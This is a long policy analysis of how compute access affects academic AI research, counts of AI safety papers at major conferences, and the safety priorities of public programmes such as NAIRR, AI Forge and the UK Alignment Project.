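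More compute doesn't seem to bring many more citations either. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, analysed 13,921 papers on language processing from 2020 to 2025. Among papers published up to 2023 that described their hardware, the 20% with the most computing power accounted for 84 to 90% of all computing power each year, but only 27 to 32% of citations. After adjusting for topic, year and other differences, they found that ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation rank only 3.5 percentage points higher.

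These studies miss experiments that nobody could afford to run, because those never appear in published papers. Their records of computing power are also incomplete. Only 38.5% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' collection gave both the type and the number of chips. A researcher who queries a company's model over the internet may report no hardware while using a great deal of someone else's.

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. The sample is small and was recruited partly through social media, where people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. However, Hao and colleagues' median of four GPUs suggests that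 the hardware figures are roughly right.

Academics may be short of computing partly because they lack engineering support. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training one language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would take 41 days on four GPUs with standard settings, but 18 days after they tuned the software. A support engineer who made such changes for every user could more than double the amount of this kind of work a public cluster can complete.

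A larger survey, reported in *Resource Democratization*, found less dissatisfaction. Its respondents, more than 500 AI researchers, worried more about finding talent and data than about compute, and academics differed little from people in industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reports that the heaviest users of compute worry about it most.

Gelles and Kinoshita, who worked on the larger survey, suggested in an interview with AIhub that academics have already settled in subfields that don't require much compute. If so, the respondents' limited concern about compute is weak evidence that scarcity is harmless. Scarcity may have had most of its effect years earlier, when these people chose what to study, and people who wanted to train large models may have left for industry.

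### Whether AI research has narrowed

If compute affects what researchers study, the spread of compute-intensive methods might have made AI research less varied. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the range of topics in AI preprints. Variety increased as deep learning spread, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall. Companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities and public institutes. Elite American universities, which often collaborate with companies, also covered a fairly narrow range, so smaller institutions may have preserved some of the variety.

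The organisations with the most compute thus did some of the least varied research, whereas XSEDE users' research became more varied when they received more compute. Companies concentrate on topics they can sell, even when they have spare chips. The XSEDE study compares similar projects with different allocations, so it is better evidence of the effect of compute itself.

Besiroglu and colleagues studied the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. Where words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in abstracts, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73%. Academics may have moved away from expensive topics, but this share would also fall if companies published many more papers while academics published as many as before, or if more academics began to write papers with companies.

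More recently, Hao and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers at eight major conferences that involved foundation models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. They identified these papers by keywords, so some of the growth may be relabelling. Academics had very little compute during this period, so scarcity evidently didn't keep them away from large models, though it may have affected what they did with them.

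### Does scarcity favour the study of existing models?

A university group that can't train a large model can still study one that a company has released, as interpretability and evaluation research often does. Scarce compute might therefore push academics towards safety research, and ample access to a general-purpose cluster might draw some of them back into training their own models.

Economists would describe this as a change in comparative advantage, which depends on what a group gives up to do a piece of work. The following figures are invented.

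| Group | Papers a year if it only analyses models | Papers a year if it only trains models | Training papers given up per analysis paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with little compute | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| University with free general compute | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Company | 10 | 20 | 2 |

Free compute lets the university write more analysis papers, but for each one it must now give up three times as many training papers as before. The university still has a comparative advantage over the company in analysis, but a smaller one. If its researchers like training models, they may use the new compute for that, and analysis would become a smaller share of their work.

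There is some evidence for this account. Google released the language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers on BERT and related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics and found that 57% used GPUs to analyse models, while 17% trained models from scratch, and only small ones. Of the papers Hao and colleagues collected, 49% concerned models already in use and 13% concerned initial training, the only stage that took significantly more GPUs than the others. The subjects that needed the most calculation also benefited most from the early campus computers.

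These studies do not show that more compute would lead academics to analyse models less. The growth in BERT papers may have had more to do with Google releasing a useful model for free than with a shortage of chips, just as the Kinect attracted researchers because it was cheap and convenient. Many papers on models already in use are about making them faster, which is capabilities research. The survey also has no comparison group of academics with plenty of compute, who might analyse models just as often.

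Analysis can also require substantial computing power. Chen and colleagues found that papers on datasets and evaluation reported more computing power than the typical language-processing paper. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that most of their respondents would run more expensive experiments if they could, but those might include analysing larger models as well as training them. Whether public infrastructure can steer AI toward safety research will therefore depend on how much computing power particular safety experiments need.

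Free general compute would probably increase the number of academic papers that analyse models, since it makes those experiments cheaper too. Their share is more likely to fall than their number, and the campus computers are the best evidence for a fall in share. Besiroglu and colleagues saw a similar risk and recommended that public compute favour interpretability, safety and other work that companies are likely to neglect.

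### A lottery for GPU time

No study seems to have given out GPU time by lottery and followed what winners and losers went on to study. Boudou and McKeon's study comes closest, but XSEDE used a formula rather than a lottery, and its users came from across the sciences. A facility that already has to turn away good applicants could run such an experiment at little extra cost.

Reviewers would first remove proposals that are unsafe or technically hopeless. The facility would then randomly assign the remaining applicants to one of three groups: compute for any AI research, the same amount for safety research only, or no compute. This would separate the effect of providing compute from the effect of restricting it to safety research.

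To test whether computing access steers researchers toward safety, a facility has to hold the lottery for computing time before applicants choose a subject. Each applicant could submit two short outlines, one for a safety project and one for a project on any subject. Writing the safety outline might interest some losing applicants in safety, which would make the effect of the computing time look smaller than it is. The facility should also enter whole research groups in the lottery, since a winner could easily share time with a colleague who lost.

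Some winners will never use their time. *After the Award* (2026), an analysis of ten schemes that offer researchers AI models or compute, warns that administrators may count an award as access even when nobody can activate it. An evaluator should therefore compare everyone offered compute with everyone refused it. Comparing only the users with the losers would favour the programme, because people who make use of an award are probably better organised. Suppose 12% of those offered compute later publish safety research, against 9% of the losers, and 60% of those offered it use it. The offer raised the figure by three percentage points. If it had no effect on people who ignored it, the effect on those who used it was

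3 / 0.6 = 5 percentage points.

The draw would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average proportion across the two groups and d is the difference to detect. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the proportion who publish safety research, each group needs about 700 people. With two groups receiving compute, that means 1,400 awards. The NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* A rise from 10% to 20% would need only about 200 people in each group, or 400 awards, so one national programme could detect a large effect but might have to pool its results with another country's to detect a modest one.

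Managers who dislike refusing good projects could keep XSEDE's system and randomise the size of the cut, giving some applicants 60% of what reviewers recommend and others 90%. Evaluators could then measure how the amount of compute affects what people study, but they couldn't measure the effect of restricting compute to safety research unless the facility randomised that too. In either design, they would need to read all the papers applicants publish over the next several years, including work done on other machines.

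## What counts of AI safety papers show

No facility has yet run a lottery of this kind, so the main evidence on what AI researchers choose to study comes from counts of their papers. The counts all show that safety research has grown quickly, but their estimates of its share of AI research range from about 2% to about 12%. They use different definitions of safety and different totals for AI research.

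### A broad definition applied to all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses one of the broadest definitions of AI safety research. ETO counts an article if its main subject is making AI systems work as intended in real use "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on robustness, explainability, biased training data and user training, but excludes most work on privacy or public policy.

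Georgetown staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them keyword searches, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article as safety research. ETO used these rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained a classifier on those labels. Mistakes in the rules can carry over to the classifier, which ETO says sometimes flags irrelevant articles.

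ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. It found that safety research grew 315% over that period and made up roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023 and found growth of 312%, but the share was still about 2%.

Each 2% figure covers six years together, so safety's share could have changed within that period. Researchers published more than four times as many safety articles in 2022 as in 2017, an increase of 315%. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that all AI research more than doubled over the same years. If it had exactly doubled, safety's share would have roughly doubled too.

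More recent data suggest a slightly higher share. ETO credits American organisations with 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in all. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Dividing 56,000 by two million gives a safety share of just under 3%.

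### Every paper at three conferences

The most detailed count, from 2026, uses a narrower definition but finds a higher share, because it covers only leading conferences. It includes all 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 by three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety of highly capable systems, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper.

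| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share of safety papers rose about 25-fold, but that multiple is sensitive to small changes because there were only nine safety papers in 2019. Three more that year would have cut it to 19. The jump between 2023 and 2024 is more reliable because it involves far more papers. Safety research gained share even as other AI research at the conferences grew from 6,518 papers in 2023 to 11,505 in 2025. Safety papers made up about one in nine of the additional papers over that period.

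The classifier found only nine safety papers in 2019, so it can't often have mistaken other work for safety research that year. If it had done so for 1% of papers, it would have found about 27. It may make this mistake more often with recent papers, since so many of them discuss language models.

| Subject | Papers | Subject | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Multi-agent safety | 45 |
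| Alignment training | 457 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Control | 9 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Monitoring | 53 | Biorisk | 3 |
| | | AI welfare | 2 |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Control is research on ways to limit the harm from a model that is trying to misbehave. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The four largest subjects account for 73% of safety papers, while control and model organisms have hardly any.

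Part of the reason is that the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where the dedicated safety community publishes much of its work. The count also doesn't measure how much a paper reduces serious risks. And since it covers only accepted papers, a rise could mean that researchers are doing more safety work or that reviewers have become more willing to accept it.

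Silva found almost the same rise among 69,290 papers at ten conferences, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the two counts share many papers, both used DeepSeek models and both drew the boundary of safety in nearly the same place. Silva did check the labels against a second model from another developer. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research. On whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper, they agreed 85% of the time, but since both usually answered yes, they would have agreed on about 72% by luck. Correcting for luck gives

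κ = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. This question affects the size of the share, because almost a third of the papers that first passed as safety research failed it. A human reviewer sided with Silva's original model in 29 of the 34 disagreements on this question.

The two counts differ more in their breakdown by subject than in their totals. In the count of three conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, whereas Silva found that interpretability and related work made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. One likely reason is that Silva treats attacks on image-recognition systems as reliability research.

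### How definitions and social networks change the count

Broader definitions of safety give larger shares but can show slower growth. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) did a keyword search of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and language-processing conferences, using a definition that includes hate speech and factual errors. They found that safety's share of papers rose from 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025, an increase of a third. The share in the three-conference count grew sixfold over the same years.

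In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, about 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9% both.

Silva compared the two studies' labels for 4,317 of these papers. The labels mostly agreed about ethics, but Silva's model classed only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's 1,882 safety papers as safety. It classed 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller count robustness and verification as safety, and their keywords also matched papers that use safety terms in another sense. A facility that reserved compute for safety research using Silva's definition would exclude nearly three quarters of the papers that Roytburg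 and Miller consider safety research.

A newer definition of safety research can exclude work that once seemed central. In 2022, Toner and Acharya counted 15,197 safety papers in eight groups. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, such as the stop sign with stickers. Silva would exclude the adversarial-example papers that concern image recognition.

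Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 17% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 22% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. The two communities are evidently somewhat separate. But just over half of these authors had used both safety and ethics keywords, so the groups overlap more than one would expect from the 83% figure.

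Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the communities is fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the communities. The figure was still 53% with shuffled community labels, so most of this dependence comes from the structure of the whole network, in which a few prolific people work with many others.

The network analysis leaves out authors with only one paper, who made up 78% of the total and must include many newcomers. Other counts rely even more on established networks. For example, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) assembled its safety papers partly from a list of 35 laboratories and selected individual authors. This method finds the work of known safety researchers but can easily miss a computer scientist elsewhere who has just written a first paper on red-teaming. In recent years, such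 outsiders have written most of the safety papers at the leading conferences.

### Who wrote the additional papers

The count of three conferences includes a search of each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then judged whether each match was a real link or just a mention. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 with available full text.

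Linked papers increased by 145 and unlinked papers by 800, so about 85% of the growth came from outside the tracked organisations. The search probably missed some links, perhaps a tenth of the affiliations. Even if it had missed half of the links in 2026, more than two thirds of the growth would still have come from elsewhere.

The dedicated community grew quickly too. Papers linked to it made up about 1.3% of the papers the conferences accepted in 2026, nearly four times the share of all safety research in 2019. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Google DeepMind led 42 but had at least one author on 107. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder.

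A link between a funder and a paper doesn't prove that the funder caused the paper, since the authors might have written it anyway. Funders may also have influenced papers that have no link to them. For example, a student with no safety grant may have chosen the subject after reading a paper that one of these funders paid for.

### Why safety research grew

Capable chatbots gave researchers something new to study, and models that anyone could download let them study it without training their own. Growth in safety papers started soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, concentrated on language models and included many people with no safety funding, as we would expect if chatbots and downloadable models were the main cause. The largest proportional jump in the three-conference count came in 2024. Silva found that red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew with the spread of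 chat models, while agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to under 1% in 2025.

Robustness research had grown in a similar way earlier. Toner and Acharya found almost no robustness papers from before 2014 in the groups they studied. Papers in 2014 and 2015 showed that changes too small for people to see could make an image classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Researchers could reproduce this striking failure on ordinary models, and work on the problem took off around 2017.

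A rough calculation shows how much of the recent growth the spread of generative AI could explain. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that such research rose from about 15% of papers at their conferences in 2022 to about 50% in 2025. If safety research had only kept pace, its share in the three-conference count would have risen from 1.0% to

1.0% × 50 / 15 = 3.3%.

It actually reached 6.1%. The calculation is rough, because not every safety paper is about generative AI and the two studies cover different conferences. But it suggests that researchers working on these models also became more likely to choose safety questions.

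Demand from companies may be one reason for the growth. Both this explanation and the previous one predict growth at about the time companies began selling chatbots, so timing can't distinguish them. The papers' subjects are more informative, because companies should favour work that helps them sell a product. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six leading American universities. About 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' concerned safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while only the universities still paid much attention to ethics and bias.

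Academics seem to neglect some of the same subjects as companies. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten on how AI affects users' thinking or mental health, and none on whether people lose skills by relying on it. They suggest that academic research now tends to follow the companies' agenda. The gap may also exist because such effects are hard to measure with a benchmark, or because studies of users appear at other conferences. Interpretability fits Chalkidis and Søgaard's explanation less well, since it is the largest subject but has fewer obvious uses in a product than safeguards or alignment training.

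Companies' own publications are a poor guide to how much safety research they do. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which could account for some of the fall. They also noted that the companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable.

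That secrecy affects every count of published papers. If companies had withheld a hypothetical 3,000 capabilities results in 2026, counting them with the conference papers would lower the safety share from 8.3% to 6.7%. Companies also withhold some safety research. Counting it would raise the share, but probably by less if companies consider capabilities research more valuable to competitors.

Early philanthropic funders may have influenced people they never paid. If so, the number of safety papers should grow several years after the spending, and the growth should appear in subjects that the dedicated community started. Open Philanthropy's annual spending on technical safety research reached about $82 million in 2021, but the three conferences accepted only 31 safety papers that year. A delay is plausible because research agendas and trained students take time to spread. The evidence on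 subjects is mixed. Interpretability became popular far beyond the organisations that first promoted it as safety research, but control and model organisms, which are more closely tied to the dedicated community, remain almost absent from these conferences.

Early safety research may also have helped to create the chatbots that later researchers studied. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system from people's judgements of its behaviour, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers later used it to make language models helpful enough to sell as assistants, so the early funders and the chatbots are not entirely separate explanations. The method did at least as much for capabilities as for safety, which suggests that steering research towards safety may also advance capabilities.

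Researchers could test the funders' indirect influence by following citations, as Carley and Porter did for nanotechnology. If authors with no safety funding mostly cite papers from the dedicated community, that community probably influenced them. If they instead cite mainstream work on language models and one another, something else probably led them to safety research.

Relabelling made nanotechnology research hard to count. If the same is happening in AI safety, safety papers should increase quickly in neighbouring subjects while the experiments stay much the same. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) reports that the prominent terms in OpenAI's publications changed from "policy" in the late 2010s to "safety" and "risk" by the early 2020s, and more recently to "alignment". The classifiers use only titles and abstracts, so they could count a similar change in academic wording as new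 work.

Some of the growth in safety papers may be relabelling. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share of papers rose by about five percentage points under the narrow definition but only three under the broad one. Other subjects within the broad definition may therefore have lost share, which would happen if researchers had started describing robustness or fairness work as alignment. It would also happen if researchers had really changed subject, or if the language-processing conferences in the broad count followed a different trend.

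Some of the growth may come from how safety is defined. Silva counts attacks on language models as safety research, so a researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2025 has moved from reliability to safety in Silva's data without changing their terminology or, perhaps, their purpose. A definition of safety that requires highly capable systems was also bound to find little research in 2019, when such systems barely existed, and more later. But relabelling and definitions probably don't explain most of the rise, because much of the recent work, such as testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime, would have made little sense before capable chatbots existed.

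### Whether public money played a part

Public money is harder to rule out as a cause. The list of tracked organisations may miss general public funders such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF). If a professor used an ordinary NSF grant to pay a student to study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions), the resulting paper would then count as unlinked. Many of the 800 additional papers could have been funded this way.

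Ordinary grants let researchers choose their own subject, so this funding can explain how researchers could afford to study safety but not why they turned to it after 2023. Governments began spending large sums specifically on AI safety at about that time, including roughly $20 million from NSF. This money came too late to explain much of the jump in 2024, because researchers submitted most of that year's papers between September 2023 and May 2024. It could have contributed to the growth in 2025 and 2026.

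The international figures suggest that causes other than American philanthropy mattered. On ETO's broad definition, annual safety articles with American authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 365% for China and 1,481% for India, which started from a much smaller base. Researchers in China and India had the same chatbots to study, but may also have had growing support from their governments. Regulation is another possible cause. Toner and Acharya suggest that a 2016 European privacy law, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, may have encouraged interpretability research in Europe.

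Someone could settle part of this with little work by searching the acknowledgements of the same papers again for public funders and public computing facilities, and doing the same for a sample of papers that are not about safety. If a facility appeared no more often in the safety papers, it probably wasn't drawing people towards the subject. If it appeared more often, an evaluator would still have to check whether its users had worked on safety before they got the compute. Comparing the conference share before and after a facility opened would be misleading, because the share rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.1% in 2025, and any facility that opened in between would appear to have quadrupled it.

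## What public AI computing programmes have done for safety research

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) opened in January 2024, when the number of safety papers was growing fastest, but it can't explain that year's jump because its first users received compute in May, after researchers had submitted most of that year's papers. Its organisers initially gave priority to safety research, so its records show what happens to such a priority in a general facility.

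Through NAIRR, which has no supercomputer of its own, NSF and its partners pool time on existing machines, cloud credits and access to companies' models. Researchers apply for a share through one website. CSET estimated in 2024 that the original machines together had the capacity of about 5,000 H100s, a chip widely used for AI. Summit, an ageing supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied 87.5% of that and was due to close within months. Most of the machines also had other users, and several were already nearly full. By January 2026, the federally supported machines available through NAIRR contained about 1,360 H100s or similar chips, a quarter of the number in Isambard-AI, and NAIRR's users still had to share them with others.

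### How safety moved down the list

NAIRR's first call for proposals had a single theme, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". As Dillon (2024) reported in *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*, it ran until 1 March 2024 and was for projects with one of five aims:

- testing and verifying AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
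- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- making them harder to attack
- ensuring that they respect social values and safety guarantees

Under the NAIRR Pilot instructions, fit with the theme was the first review criterion, and projects in areas such as health care would get only secondary consideration.

This is the closest NAIRR has come to a dedicated allocation for safety, but the theme was loosely defined. Someone building a more accurate tumour detector could claim to pursue the second aim. Only the fifth aim closely matches what alignment researchers do.

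The terms also favoured people who already had a safety project under way. NSF expected projects to finish within six months, and reviewers looked for readiness, quick progress and experience with large computers. Applicants also needed other funding, because NAIRR doesn't pay for the research itself (NAIRR Pilot, *Frequently Asked Questions*). A physicist who wanted to move into interpretability, and needed half a year to learn the methods, would have been weak on almost all of these criteria. So the call could help existing safety researchers run more experiments but was unlikely to bring many new researchers into the field.

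In May 2024 NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects of the National AI Research Resource pilot, 27 on NSF-funded machines and eight on the department's own. Some studied the safety and security of language models. Others used satellite images to map permafrost damage, built a model for aquatic science or identified agricultural pests, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024).

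NSF seems to have welcomed this mixture. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that its director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, praised the projects' "unbelievable span" of places, ideas and applications. The type of machine may also have affected the mixture, because Summit accepted only projects that needed at least a fifth of it, and few academic safety researchers work at that scale. We don't know what else researchers proposed, so we can't tell whether any safety project lost its place to an applied one.

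On the day of that announcement, NSF and its partners opened a much wider call, and the wording has changed again since.

| Date | Subjects NAIRR listed for applicants | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | One theme | The theme itself |
| May 2024 | 13 focus areas | One area, shared with reliability, security and privacy |
| January 2026 | Six focus areas | Part of one area, as "interpretability, security and trust" |

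The May 2024 list, on the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page, also included cancer treatment, water and electricity grids, and manufacturing. The 2026 list, from the presentation *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), has six areas. The first combines interpretability, security and trust with "AI methods that enable scientific discovery", and the word "safety" no longer appears in any of them.

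Most of the widening happened in May 2024, under the administration whose executive order on safe and trustworthy AI had led to the pilot, so the change of president in January 2025 doesn't explain most of it. In an article published the day after NAIRR launched, Dillon wrote that an open call would probably follow in the spring, so the priority on safety seems to have been temporary from the start.

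Meanwhile, NSF's statement of NAIRR's overall goals became slightly more specific. In April 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) gave the fourth goal as advancing "public trust in AI", which publicity alone might achieve. By September, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) had changed this to advancing "AI interpretability, security, and trust". Safety therefore remains one of NAIRR's purposes, but it no longer has an advantage over other subjects when reviewers allocate computing time, and that allocation is what could affect a researcher's choice of subject.

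### How many NAIRR projects concern safety

NSF says NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects, but doesn't say how many of them concern safety. A reasonable way to count the safety projects is to include a project if its main question is whether an AI system behaves as intended, how to make it do so, or how it works internally. Projects that use AI to study something else would not qualify, even if the applicant promised a trustworthy model.

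The rule is easy to try on the projects that NSF has chosen to publicise. Antypas highlighted four in 2025, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a review of the pilot, highlighted five. A project on agricultural pests is on both lists, which leaves eight. Three of them count as safety research:

- a study of how to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave
- a test of whether attackers can get AI coding assistants to slip malicious code into normal-looking programs
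- the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for studying the inside of models

A fourth project, on whether compressed language models stay accurate and robust, is borderline. KnotGym is an evaluation in which models try to tie and untie virtual ropes, but the rule excludes it because it measures a skill that robots will need.

Safety projects almost certainly don't make up three-eighths of all 800 projects, as they do of NSF's eight examples, because agencies choose such examples to show variety. Even if NSF had picked the eight at random, three safety projects would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

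NSF's ordinary grants offer a better starting point, since NAIRR's applicants need existing funding and many get it from NSF. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* analysed NSF's AI grants and found that about 6% of the funding went to robustness and 2% to interpretability. If NAIRR's 800 projects were split the same way, about 64 would concern robustness or interpretability. Adding fairness, at 2%, and privacy, which had risen to about 5%, would bring the total to about 120. These are rough guesses, because they treat shares of money as shares of projects, the grants analysed may have had a different mix from recent ones, and other agencies also fund NAIRR's users.

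If the true figure is near 8%, it is close to the safety share at leading AI conferences in 2025 and 2026, although those counts defined safety more narrowly. NAIRR would then be supporting safety research roughly in proportion to what researchers already do, and would have almost no effect on safety's share of the field.

One person could properly count the safety projects in a few days, because NAIRR publishes the title, abstract and lead researcher of every project. It would be most useful to compare projects from the first call with those from the wider calls that followed. If the share of safety projects fell sharply after May 2024, the first call's theme affected who got compute. To find out whether it also affected what researchers studied, the evaluator would have to check what the lead researchers had published before they applied.

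### What the newer American programmes pay for

NAIRR had no secure budget in its first years. In June 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025) noted that Congress had neither fully authorised nor fully funded NAIRR. In September 2026, NSF made the largest commitment since then, awarding the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an Operations Center with colleagues in Texas.

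The Operations Center won't add compute. NSF's rules for the award don't allow it to buy or run the machines that researchers use, carry out research or hold competitions to choose new resources. The Center's $7 million a year will pay for a single website, user support, training and coordination with the organisations that supply the machines. That could still be valuable, since software support alone can more than double what a group gets out of its chips, but it helps all users alike.

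The centre's leaders describe its purpose mainly as scientific discovery. Its deputy director, Ashley Atkins, said it specifically supports the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*). The centre's goals still include interpretability, security and trust.

However, NSF has made the centre responsible for defining how to measure NAIRR's success, which could matter for safety. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years. Recording each project's subject and each applicant's earlier work would produce most of the data an evaluator needs. If the centre counts only users, courses and papers, NAIRR could look successful without anyone knowing whether it had advanced its fourth goal.

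In August 2026 NSF announced a larger programme with a narrower purpose, committing $100 million to State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs to drive "AI-enabled scientific discovery". It will support up to ten hubs at first. States, universities, companies and philanthropists will supply most of the computing equipment, while NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and training. A hub could let a safety researcher use its machines, but nothing in NSF's announcement particularly encourages this. Most of the projects will presumably apply AI to subjects such as biology or materials. By adding to AI research outside safety, they will slightly reduce safety's share of the total, even if they take nothing away from safety researchers.

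The US government is still interested in safety research, but its newest programme devoted to it offers money and is separate from NAIRR. In June 2026 NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced AI Forge, a university forum on interpretability, adversarial robustness and control. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) reports that individual projects would receive between $750,000 and $3 million. The agencies also published 15 research problems, all related to national security. AI Forge was still gathering ideas from universities at that point, so it has no results yet. Because it is a targeted call with substantial grants, it is more likely to change what people study than a line in NAIRR's list of focus areas. If its grantees run their experiments on NAIRR, the number of safety projects there will rise, and people may credit NAIRR with an increase that resulted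 from AI Forge's funding.

### The Alignment Project in the United Kingdom

Britain also funds safety research separately from its public computers. The Alignment Project, run by the government's AI Security Institute, gives grants for alignment research and can add cloud credits for compute-heavy experiments. Its first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The organisers shortlisted 101 and funded 60 from a total of £27 million. If the whole sum went to those 60, the average grant was £450,000.

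By April 2025, after more than a year, NAIRR had received just over 600 requests for free compute across all subjects, fewer than the Alignment Project received in one round of grants for alignment alone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because NAIRR accepts only researchers based in the United States, while the Alignment Project took applications from abroad. NAIRR had approved about 350 projects, more than half of the requests it received, while the Alignment Project funded at most 7.5% of its applications. At least among applicants, money for alignment was much harder to get than NAIRR's compute.

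The number of institutions suggests that interest reached well beyond the established safety groups. Institutions submitted fewer than two applications each on average, so a few well-known laboratories can't have written most of them. Some applicants must have been new to alignment. Others will have worked on related problems, such as proving that software meets its specification, and some may have reworded existing plans to fit the call. The headline figures don't separate these groups or show how many of the 60 winners were newcomers. Reading each winner's publications from the previous five years would show how many were new to alignment.

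The 41 shortlisted teams that received no funding would make a good comparison group, since the organisers evidently thought well of their proposals. If 80% of the funded teams and 50% of the unfunded teams later published alignment research, the groups would be just large enough to show the difference, but they would be too small to detect a gap of ten percentage points.

It isn't clear that the project will last. The organisers announced a second round for summer 2026, but later said on the project's website that a similar programme that year was unlikely. This is a serious problem for newcomers. A researcher who spends the first year of a two-year grant learning the subject will soon need new funding, and may find more of it in their old field. Many of the American scientists who won targeted medical grants went back to their earlier interests when the money ended.

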